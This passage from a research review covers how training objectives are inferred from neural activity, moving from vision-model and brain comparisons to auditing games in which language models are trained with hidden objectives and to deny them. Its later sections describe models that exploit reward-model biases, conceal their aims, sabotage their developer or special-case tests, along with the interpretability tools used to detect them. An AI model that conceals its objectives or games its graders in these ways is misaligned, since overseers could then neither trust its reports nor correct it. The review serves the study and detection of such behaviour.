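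Results from vision support this. Networks with very different designs converge on shared dimensions, and those are the ones that match the brain. But the principle is about inferring solutions from tasks, and identifying an objective requires the reverse. If naming objects and contrastive learning each had only one good solution, and it was the same for both, a researcher who found it in the brain could not tell which objective had produced it. Researchers can identify the objective only if each candidate has few good solutions and shares none of them with the others.

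Navigation provides an example of a task that is too easy. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that path integration does not constrain a network enough, and suggest adding further demands: firing rates that are never negative, a very large number of distinguishable positions, resistance to errors, and information spread evenly across cells. This resembles Cao and Yamins's argument, and the models that produce several grid-cell modules also combine more than one demand. However, researchers chose these demands knowing what grid cells look like. These demands would be better evidence about the objective if they also predicted something nobody had yet measured.

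Task difficulty also cannot constrain activity that has no effect on the outputs, such as the elephants that Braun and colleagues hid in a digit classifier. The principle therefore needs a further assumption, such as that connections are noisy or that the number of neurons is limited.

### Changing the animal's training

Researchers can also test whether an objective drives changes in the brain by removing it. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded up to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice. Some mice learned tasks for a reward, while others saw the same images without a reward. Most of the changes in the visual cortex appeared in both groups, so they seem to have come from unsupervised learning rather than from the reward.

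This is more direct evidence than a tie between two networks, because the experimenters controlled what the animals could learn from. It rules out reward as the main cause of these changes, but does not show which unsupervised objective was responsible. It also concerns a laboratory task, not the evolution and early development of the visual system. One signal did depend on the reward. In the mice that learned the task, activity in the anterior visual areas rose in anticipation of the reward, and Zhong and colleagues suggest this signal might contribute to supervised learning.

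## Testing model comparison on networks whose training is known

When networks with different objectives predict brain recordings equally well, the objectives may produce much the same activity, or the scores may fail to reflect a difference. We can't tell which by testing on a real brain, because nobody knows how it was trained. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, therefore replaced the brain with an artificial network and checked whether the standard scores identified the candidate network that matched it.

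The first test scored networks against real recordings from macaque visual cortex. It included convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and transformers, which combine information from distant parts of it. These designs differ greatly, but the standard deviation of their scores was only 0.021 in area V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. V1 was the only area where some networks scored clearly higher than the rest, and those networks had built-in features copied from V1.

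### Two scores and an index

Han and colleagues ran the test with a known answer on six network designs: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a network with recurrent connections (CORnet-S), a transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between patches of an image. Each design served as the target in turn. The candidate with the same design usually differed from the target only in its random starting weights. The conditions were much easier than with a brain because there was no noise, the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, and the right answer was always among the candidates.

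The first score came from linear regression, used to predict the responses of the target's units instead of neurons. A candidate's score for a target layer was the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, using the candidate's best-performing layer.

The second score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), has no weights to fit. It compares the two networks' tables of similarities between images:

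CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the activity matrices of the two networks, with a row for each image, a column for each unit, and each unit's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose both networks have two uncorrelated units that carry the same two signals, with variances of 1 and 1 in the first network and 1 and 9 in the second. Regression can undo the difference in scale, so it gives a perfect score, while CKA gives (1 × 1 + 1 × 9) / (√2 × √82) = 0.78.

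To measure how well a score singles out the right candidate, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

(score of the right candidate − average score of the others) / (score of the right candidate + average score of the others)

If the right candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.14. If the right candidate's score equals the others' average, the index is 0. A positive index does not guarantee that the right candidate scores highest. The other five could score 0.85, 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5, which also average 0.6, and the candidate with 0.85 would be chosen instead.

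### When the wrong architecture won

Under linear regression, the right design scored highest for most target layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, ResNet18's activity sometimes matched CORnet-S best, which would have led a researcher to infer recurrent connections that ResNet18 doesn't have. Under CKA, the right design always scored highest, though some wrong ones came close. The gap between right and wrong designs widened when the researchers used every unit in the target.

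Photographs and pictures of synthetic objects also gave a higher index than images of texture and noise, which a popular benchmark uses for V1 and V2, even in the early layers that are supposed to correspond to those areas. The texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, so its size may explain part of the gap.

Neuroscientists are more likely to ask about a general type of design than about one exact network. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving out the target's own design. For a ResNet34 target, the two types' scores did not differ significantly in seven layers under CKA and in six under regression. Han and colleagues also noticed that AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, so regression scores may be close to the highest that a correct model would get.

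All these networks had learned to label the same photographs. The study varied their architecture and not their objective, so it shows that the wrong network can score well, but not how often a network trained on the wrong objective would.

### Where the objective shows

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on the same ImageNet images with nine different objectives (loss functions), eight networks for each. Average accuracy ranged only from 77.0% to 77.9%. Measured with CKA, the choice of loss made little difference in the first two-thirds of the network but produced consistent differences in the last third.

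The differences in the late layers were large. When Kornblith and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise models of car from the last hidden layer, its accuracy was 60.3% for networks trained with log loss but only 15.3% for those trained with a form of squared error. A researcher who recorded only from the middle layers would have had almost no chance of telling the two objectives apart.

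*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with a bigger change of objective. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on small images, training some networks with labels and others with SimCLR, the contrastive method described earlier. The signal passed from block to block stayed similar between the two kinds of network through the middle layers and diverged in the last few.

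They then measured how well each network met each objective. In SimCLR networks, responses to altered versions of the same image became more similar in deeper layers. This did not happen in supervised networks, even though they were tested with milder alterations. Both kinds of network increasingly grouped images by category, with stronger grouping in the supervised ones. Grouping by category is therefore weak evidence that a network learned from labels, while insensitivity to SimCLR's alterations is better evidence that it was trained on the contrastive objective.

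The choice of measure also affects whether the two objectives appear to differ. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measured the loss of accuracy. A SimCLR network and a supervised one were as interchangeable as two supervised networks with different starting weights. But CKA showed a larger difference between networks with different objectives than between networks with different starting weights. Both results can be right, because a later layer may be able to use activity that is arranged quite differently from what it received in training.

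### Sorting networks by objective

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested which measures best separate families of networks. They divided 35 networks trained on ImageNet into six families: convolutional networks and transformers, each trained either with or without labels, and two hybrid designs trained with labels. The last column of the table gives the probability that a pair of networks from the same family scores higher than a pair from different families, which would be 0.5 by guessing.

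| Measure | Differences it ignores | Same-family pair scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Table of similarities between images | Rotation | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | Order of the units | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 0.90 |
| Linear regression | Any linear map | 0.81 |

Linear regression, the standard score in brain comparisons, did worst. However, these figures don't measure how accurately objectives can be identified, because the families differ in architecture as well as objective. All four convolutional networks trained without labels were ResNet-50s, while those trained with labels ranged from AlexNet to ResNet-152. A measure sensitive only to architecture could have separated the two families fairly well. Nayebi and colleagues tested whether classifiers could identify the learning rule of a held-out network, but these researchers did not run a similar test for objectives.

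A follow-up by the same group, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), provides better evidence. It combined several measures and used an algorithm to group the networks. ResNets trained without labels were closer to transformers trained without labels than to ResNets trained with labels, the opposite of what we would expect if architecture alone determined the grouping. But networks trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of images were grouped with the two hybrid designs, which had learned from labels, so training without labels evidently doesn't leave a single signature.

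A grouping found on one set of images may not hold on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision networks on 23 image sets, including animals, aircraft and medical scans. It calculated the CKA between every two networks on each set, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one set were also relatively similar on another. The correlation between the CKA values from two image sets averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

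The objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. Consistency was highest for self-supervised networks and lowest between supervised networks and those trained to match images to captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a network's features to particular categories, which may be missing from a new set of images. They acknowledge that networks with different objectives also differed in their training data. For example, only the caption-trained networks had learned from the largest collections, and none of them had learned from ImageNet.

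A correlation of 0.756 means that the ranking of pairs largely carries over to new images, but it can't be used to identify what any network was trained to do. Researchers comparing objectives should repeat the comparison on several kinds of image, especially if the candidates include supervised networks.

Network size can also distort these comparisons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks and rises with the number of units. With 1,000 images and units that vary independently and equally, CKA is about 0.09 for two unrelated layers of 100 units and 0.5 for two unrelated layers of 1,000. Picking the best-matching layers inflates the score further, and more so for deeper networks, because two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers to choose from and two 24-layer networks have 576.

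The remedy is to shuffle the order of the images for one network, which destroys any real relationship, and measure how high the score gets by chance. For measures like CKA, this correction removed most of the reported tendency of larger networks to become more alike. The networks still had similar close neighbours for each input. This similarity held across different objectives, so it is little help in telling objectives apart.

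### Simple features that dominate the scores

Even a perfectly calibrated score can favour the wrong objective if one feature accounts for most of the activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report an easy feature and a hard feature of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for new strings. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, according to *Representation Biases*.

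As a simplified example of how this affects a comparison, suppose the easy feature has a variance of 10 in such a network and the hard feature has a variance of 1. One candidate was trained only on the easy feature and represents nothing else, and another was trained only on the hard feature.

| Network | Variance of easy feature | Variance of hard feature | CKA with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
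| Target, trained on both | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on easy feature | 10 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Trained on hard feature | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

A researcher with only these two candidates would conclude that the target had been trained on the easy feature, and would miss half of its objective. Real networks showed much the same pattern, with those trained on both features looking very similar to networks trained on the easy one and very different from networks trained on the hard one.

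Lampinen and colleagues found two reasons why easy features take up more of the variance in a network's activity than hard ones. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to take up more of the variance. Hard features can also be computed in several ways that are not linearly related, which spreads their variance over more directions. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Two networks with the same objectives and behaviour can therefore have different activity because they learned their tasks in a different order, and a researcher could mistake that for a difference in objective.

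The bias also affects how neuroscientists judge a model's success. They often measure how accurately one animal's activity predicts another's and treat that accuracy as the best score a model could achieve. *Representation Biases* describes simulations in which networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained on easier tasks more than they resembled one another. A model with the wrong objective could therefore reach the supposed best score.

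Training objectives can affect such scores. In an earlier study of simple features, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), the task affected similarity much more than the architecture or the choice of layer did. But an untrained network also resembled the networks trained on an easy feature, so a high score was not evidence of training on that feature.

### Making comparisons more informative

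Researchers can choose test images on which the candidates disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) introduced a method in which researchers alter an image until two networks classify it differently, then ask people what they see. Grigg and colleagues' results suggest comparing supervised and contrastive networks on pairs of images made by altering one photograph in two different ways. A contrastive network should represent the two images more similarly than a supervised network does.

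*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tested this approach in simulations. The researchers simulated data from each candidate network, added noise, and checked whether they could identify which network had produced the data. They succeeded more often with faces chosen to make the candidates disagree than with random faces. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of similarity measure, though few studies report how they chose their inputs.

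A less flexible fit can also make networks easier to tell apart. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated people's judgements from known networks and tried to identify which network had produced them. The success rate levelled off below 80%. Making the fit more flexible improved predictions but made the networks harder to distinguish, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding about linear regression.

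Recordings made during learning may reveal objectives that are hard to identify from a trained network's activity. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the variance of the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, particularly while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. A network trained only on the easy feature would lack this cause of late growth. Nobody has yet shown that late growth can be used to identify unknown objectives, but such a test would use information that is missing from a comparison of finished networks.

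Interventions test more directly whether two networks use their activity in the same way. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a linear map from one language model's activity to another's. A criterion based on similarity and prediction accepted 12 of 20 maps that should have failed. One reason is that rotating a map at random destroys the correspondence between the models but leaves CKA, a similarity measure, unchanged. The researchers therefore disturbed the first model's activity, used the map to apply the corresponding disturbance to the second model, and compared how the two models' outputs changed.

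In the network with two features, an intervention could show that the hard feature, which accounts for 5% of the variance, is essential to one of the network's two outputs. But researchers would first have to think of testing that feature. *Representation Biases* points out that they usually choose what to test with methods that favour high-variance features, so they could confirm the role of the easy feature and never look for the hard one.

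## Language models trained to hold a known hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a language model to have a particular aim or habit, and usually also to deny having it. A second group, which does not know what the aim or habit is, investigates the model and tries to identify it. This is harder than choosing which of six candidate networks matches a target, because the investigators have no list of candidates.

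### A model trained to please its grader

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers in place of humans during reinforcement learning. Reward models can be biased. If they gave higher scores to answers that recommend a film, a model with this objective might recommend films even when asked about photosynthesis.

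Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B, in three stages:

1. They trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models.
2. They trained it on pairs of answers to favour the one that exploited more of the biases. They left out every example that involved any of five chosen biases.
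3. They used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, then trained the model to prefer answers that concealed the objective. One of the 52 biases fitted this stage, since reward models supposedly gave very low scores to answers admitting that flawed training might have affected a model.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often, although it had only read about them. Learning a separate habit for each of the other biases would not have had this effect. But a model trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way. The same documents can therefore lead to a collection of habits or to something more like a goal, depending on the training method.

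In the original game, three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. One route was to inspect the features of a sparse autoencoder, according to Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A layer's activity at one token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single unit seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list h as a sum:

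h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, each f is the strength of that feature at this token, and b is a constant. The sum includes many features, but training keeps nearly all their strengths at zero for any one token. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For example, a feature that is active on "Seine", "Louvre" and "Eiffel" probably represents Paris.

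In the rebuilt model, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a feature that was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places or urged people to vote, all of which were supposed biases. The feature was also active on the documents that described these biases. In the original Llama model, however, it responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so an investigator who relied on a description based on that model could easily have overlooked it. The researchers did not run a new game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team win.

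An AI agent can play the same auditing game repeatedly without remembering the answer, which a person can't do. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the data search were key to their success. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

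Investigators who expect a hidden objective might also suspect a harmless model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, using three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

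### Subtracting a reference model's activity

Investigators can learn much more if they have a reference model, such as the model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give both models the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and record the activity of a middle layer at the first five tokens. They subtract the reference model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the samples:

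δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_reference)

The researchers can interpret δ in two ways. They can insert it into a prompt designed to make the model name whatever the inserted activity represents. They can also add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activity while it writes, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats, the first method produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Under the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a line about coffee for cat lovers.

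Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91% of them, after sending at most five prompts to each pair of models. An agent without the results identified the subject for 39%, with 50 prompts. Identifying details was harder. The agent with the results earned one of the top two grades on a five-point scale for 30% of the models, and the agent without them for 1%.

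The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking words slightly more likely all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the reference model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them.

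Real training is much more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Broad training like that used to turn a text predictor into a chatbot left few traces or none.

### Asking questions about activity in words

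An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. They record the target model's activity v at some tokens, then write the oracle a question preceded by placeholder tokens. At each placeholder they add the recorded activity to the oracle's own activity h:

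h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

Here |h| is the length of h, so the added activity is always as strong as the oracle's own. Each oracle trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about instructions in a prompt, classified texts or predicted neighbouring words.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to play a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on the original model's activity, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The researchers warn that an oracle will usually give an answer even when its confidence is low.

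Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways to estimate how far to trust an activation oracle's answer. Having the oracle score each possible answer works best, but this requires a list of candidates, which an investigator looking for an unknown objective seldom has. Without a list, the most reliable guide is how often twenty sampled answers agree.

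An activation oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model's activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in that activity and whether an oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts.

### Whether the answers come from the target model

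Suppose a target model processes the words "the currency of the United States", and a second model, given the target's internal activity, outputs "dollar". The second model may have found "dollar" in that activity, or it may have reconstructed the prompt from the activity and then produced "dollar" using what it learned in its own training. In the second case, we learn nothing about the target model that we couldn't have learned from the prompt.

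Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether reading a model's activity reveals more than its input text does, using questions about facts such as currencies and athletes' sports. They compared a trained method that preceded activation oracles with the same language model given only the text. For Llama, both were right 64% of the time. For Ministral, the model with only the text did better, at 68% against 61%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activity, and answering from the reconstruction alone worked about as well on most of the tasks. When the reading model contained information that the target model lacked, its answers often attributed that information to the target.

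Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on facts that only the target model had been trained on. They invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, sport and so on, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. Each prompt contained only a person's name. For the three open-weight models, oracles gave the right answer about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. For Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35%. The oracles were not trained on the biographies, so some of their answers must have drawn on what the target had learned. But most answers were wrong, even though the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly.

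Running the same text through different models gives clearer evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with a related method, in which one network describes activity in words and another reconstructs the activity from the description. Three models with different secret words led to three different answers from the same text, a difference that reconstructing the text cannot explain.

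Such tests also need a check for lucky guesses. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of one set of models whose secret word was something else. Naming "book" for the model that did have that secret word is therefore much weaker evidence than naming a word that seldom appears in descriptions of other models.

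The critics are right that the reading model could pass many of the early tests from the text alone. The newer results show that verbal readings can contain information from the target model's training, but no single answer can be trusted on its own. An investigator can treat an answer as a lead and check it against the target model's behaviour.

### Which tools help an investigator

*AuditBench* compares these methods with simpler ones on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model, in one of two ways, not to confess to its behaviour.

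The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
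| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use internal activity. Tools that do use it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and then trained to conceal what they had learned by imitating evasive answers. These tools made almost no difference on models that were trained on conversations and then given the same concealment training. When the concealment training also penalised confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

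Internal tools helped much more with some behaviours than with others. On one model that was sceptical about regulating AI, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But no internal tool helped it find models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent found these by having them write the user's messages, which worked because the imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic.

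A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. These success rates therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool, and a better agent might learn more from the same evidence.

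### The same habit, easy or hard to read

The models in *AuditBench* differed in how strongly they showed their behaviour, which could have made some easier to investigate. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference. They trained 61 small models, based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, to show one of three harmless behaviours: repeating false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when discussing the military.

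They used seven training methods. Six fine-tuned a finished model on example conversations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, repeated a stage of the model's original training after changing some of the data to favour the habit. This is closer to how a developer might instil a habit by accident.

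The researchers adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. With few exceptions, each model's rate was within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On unrelated prompts, the habit appeared 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also checked that an investigator who saw only ordinary answers could rarely guess the habit, and they excluded a group of models whose habit was easier to guess.

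They then used distillation to train 96 students on other models' answers. Most of the teachers were the trained models, and the rest were instructed in the prompt to show the habit. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the habit.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
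| Models with integrated training | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

Models that behave alike can therefore be much easier or harder for an oracle to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students are hard to read because they learn from a teacher's ordinary answers, while the teacher may have learned from text in an unnatural style. If so, oracles often succeed by detecting traces of the training text rather than the habit itself.

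The ranking of training methods changed with the habit, the reading tool and the base model. Even mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using oracles, it made two models harder to read and two easier, and left four about the same. This differs from what Minder and colleagues found. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation between training runs probably does not explain the results.

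Damage from fine-tuning may explain some of the variation. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. Two of them stated the false baking facts about equally often, but one also repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, a tool that converts a layer's activity directly into likely words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A planted model can therefore be hard to read because it is realistic or because it is damaged, and a low score doesn't show which.

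These models are all small and their habits are harmless, so the exact percentages may not apply to a large model with a dangerous aim. The main finding, which doesn't depend on those percentages, is that a tool's success on one kind of planted model is not good evidence that it will succeed on another, even if the two behave the same way.

### Working without a reference model

The best results in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally required a reference model, which an outsider may not have. A developer can use earlier versions of its own models, but comparing a model with an early version reveals everything that training changed in between. Those changes mostly concern one subject in a model with a planted objective, but in a released model they include conversational style, coding, mathematics and refusals, among other things. Any of these could hide a small change in the model's objective.

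Subtraction also removes whatever the two models have in common. If both have an activity of 5 along a direction that represents a preference, the difference is zero. Investigators who compare a chatbot with the text predictor it came from could therefore miss a preference that both have.

Minder and colleagues' agent did about equally well when they compared fine-tuned chatbots with the original text predictors, so the reference need not be the version immediately before the planted training. But the planted training was narrow and came last, which probably made it stand out. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead creates a reference by fine-tuning a benign model to match the suspect model's internal activity. Prompts on which the two models still differ may be related to a hidden trigger. This method requires a benign model to start from, and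 matching the suspect too closely could copy the hidden behaviour into the reference.

Much of the benefit may come from the reference model rather than from internal activity. *Diff Mining* compares only the next-token scores of two models, and still finds words that indicate what fine-tuning taught. This resembles Rafailov and colleagues' formula for differences in reward, which also needs no internal activity.

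### Instructions in the prompt

People can also give a model an objective through instructions in its input. A company might tell its chatbot to steer customers towards a certain product, or an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page that the model reads. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) train a reader to list such instructions from the model's activity. The reader receives the activity from the last 128 tokens of the model's answer, but not the prompt or the activity recorded while the model read it.

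They train the reader with a reward for completeness and a penalty for invention:

reward = share of true instructions listed − 0.4 × share of listed items that are false − penalty for a list that is far too long or too short

Suppose the prompt contained four instructions and the reader lists five items. Three are correct, each matching a different instruction, and two are made up. The reward is 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.59. PRISM averaged 0.754 on this scale, and the best earlier method averaged 0.532.

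Finding an instruction in the prompt is different from finding an objective instilled by training. The instruction exists as text that the model can process while it answers, and the researchers know exactly what it was, whereas an objective instilled by training is spread through the weights and may never have existed as a sentence. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, oracles recovered instructions hidden in code in the prompt 59% of the time, but secret words from training only 21% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and tasks.

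PRISM's score also does not show which instructions affected the answer. Gressel and colleagues took the correct list of instructions from the prompt, so an instruction that the reader names counts as correct even if the model encoded it but did not follow it. They describe their method as a first step towards finding the instructions that steer the model.

It is sometimes possible to detect an instruction without any internal activity. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity. Amram removed any answers that looked suspicious, then used a text predictor to calculate how likely each remaining answer x was after two different introductions:

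log P(x | introduced as secretly harmful) − log P(x | introduced as ordinary)

One answer gives little evidence, so Amram added up the results for 30 answers. The total was higher for the model with the secret instruction than for an uninstructed one in 94% of comparisons. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when asked which model had written the answers. The method can only compare objectives the investigator has already thought of, but it shows that harmless-looking answers can contain evidence of an intention.

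### Habits and goals

Many of the planted behaviours are habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up, and a model with such a habit need not be trying to achieve anything. Some behaviours in *AuditBench* sound more like goals, such as making users emotionally attached, but an investigator gets full credit for describing the behaviour, whether or not the model would pursue the same end by other means.

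Researchers can distinguish a goal from a habit only by looking at situations that training did not cover. The model trained to get high scores from reward models passes this test better than most, because it exploited the five biases that its later training had left out. The feature that was active for many different biases is also consistent with a goal, but it would be weaker evidence on its own, since it might only indicate that a bias applies without causing the model to exploit it.

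Researchers who plant an objective in a model know for certain how they trained it, but not what goal it learned. An investigator who compares the model with its reference and reports "baking" may have identified only the subject of the training documents. The cat-loving model is an exception. The difference in activity pointed to cats, which the model had come to prefer, even though the visible content of its training data was only sequences of numbers.

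Most other models with planted objectives learned from text that described or demonstrated the behaviour, which may have closely linked their internal activity to words an investigator would recognise. A goal that arises unplanned from reward might develop without such text, so it might be harder to put into words even if it affects behaviour just as strongly.

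## Reinforcement learning: the reward used in training and the goal learned

In most reinforcement learning, the agent learns a goal from its reward instead of having one planted by researchers, and knowing the reward is not enough to tell which goal it learned. The agent that ran past the coin was trained on a reward, R, of 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. A different reward, R′, could give 1 for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In the levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin stood next to the wall at that end, so R and R′ would have given the same reward every time. If two agents started with the same weights and made the same random choices, but one trained on R and the other on R′, they would receive the same rewards, make the same weight changes and finish with identical weights.

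No measurement of the finished agent, or even of its whole training, could therefore show which reward was in the code. We can't learn the agent's goal by reading the code either. R and R′ disagree only in levels the agent has never seen, so knowing that its programmers wrote R doesn't tell us whether it will go for the coin or the wall. This problem differs from potential shaping, in which different numbers lead to the same behaviour, because R and R′ give the same numbers in training and differ only in the description of what earned them.

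To find out what the agent learned, researchers have to test it where R and R′ disagree. Even then the result can mislead, because an outcome is evidence of a goal only if it happens more often than it would without that goal. In a repeat of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

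*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough to change what the agent learned, so that it went for coins anywhere. An agent that ran for the wall would have missed some of its reward in the new levels, though any other goal that always coincided with the coin would still have worked.

### Inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the learned goal inside another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters that steered a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

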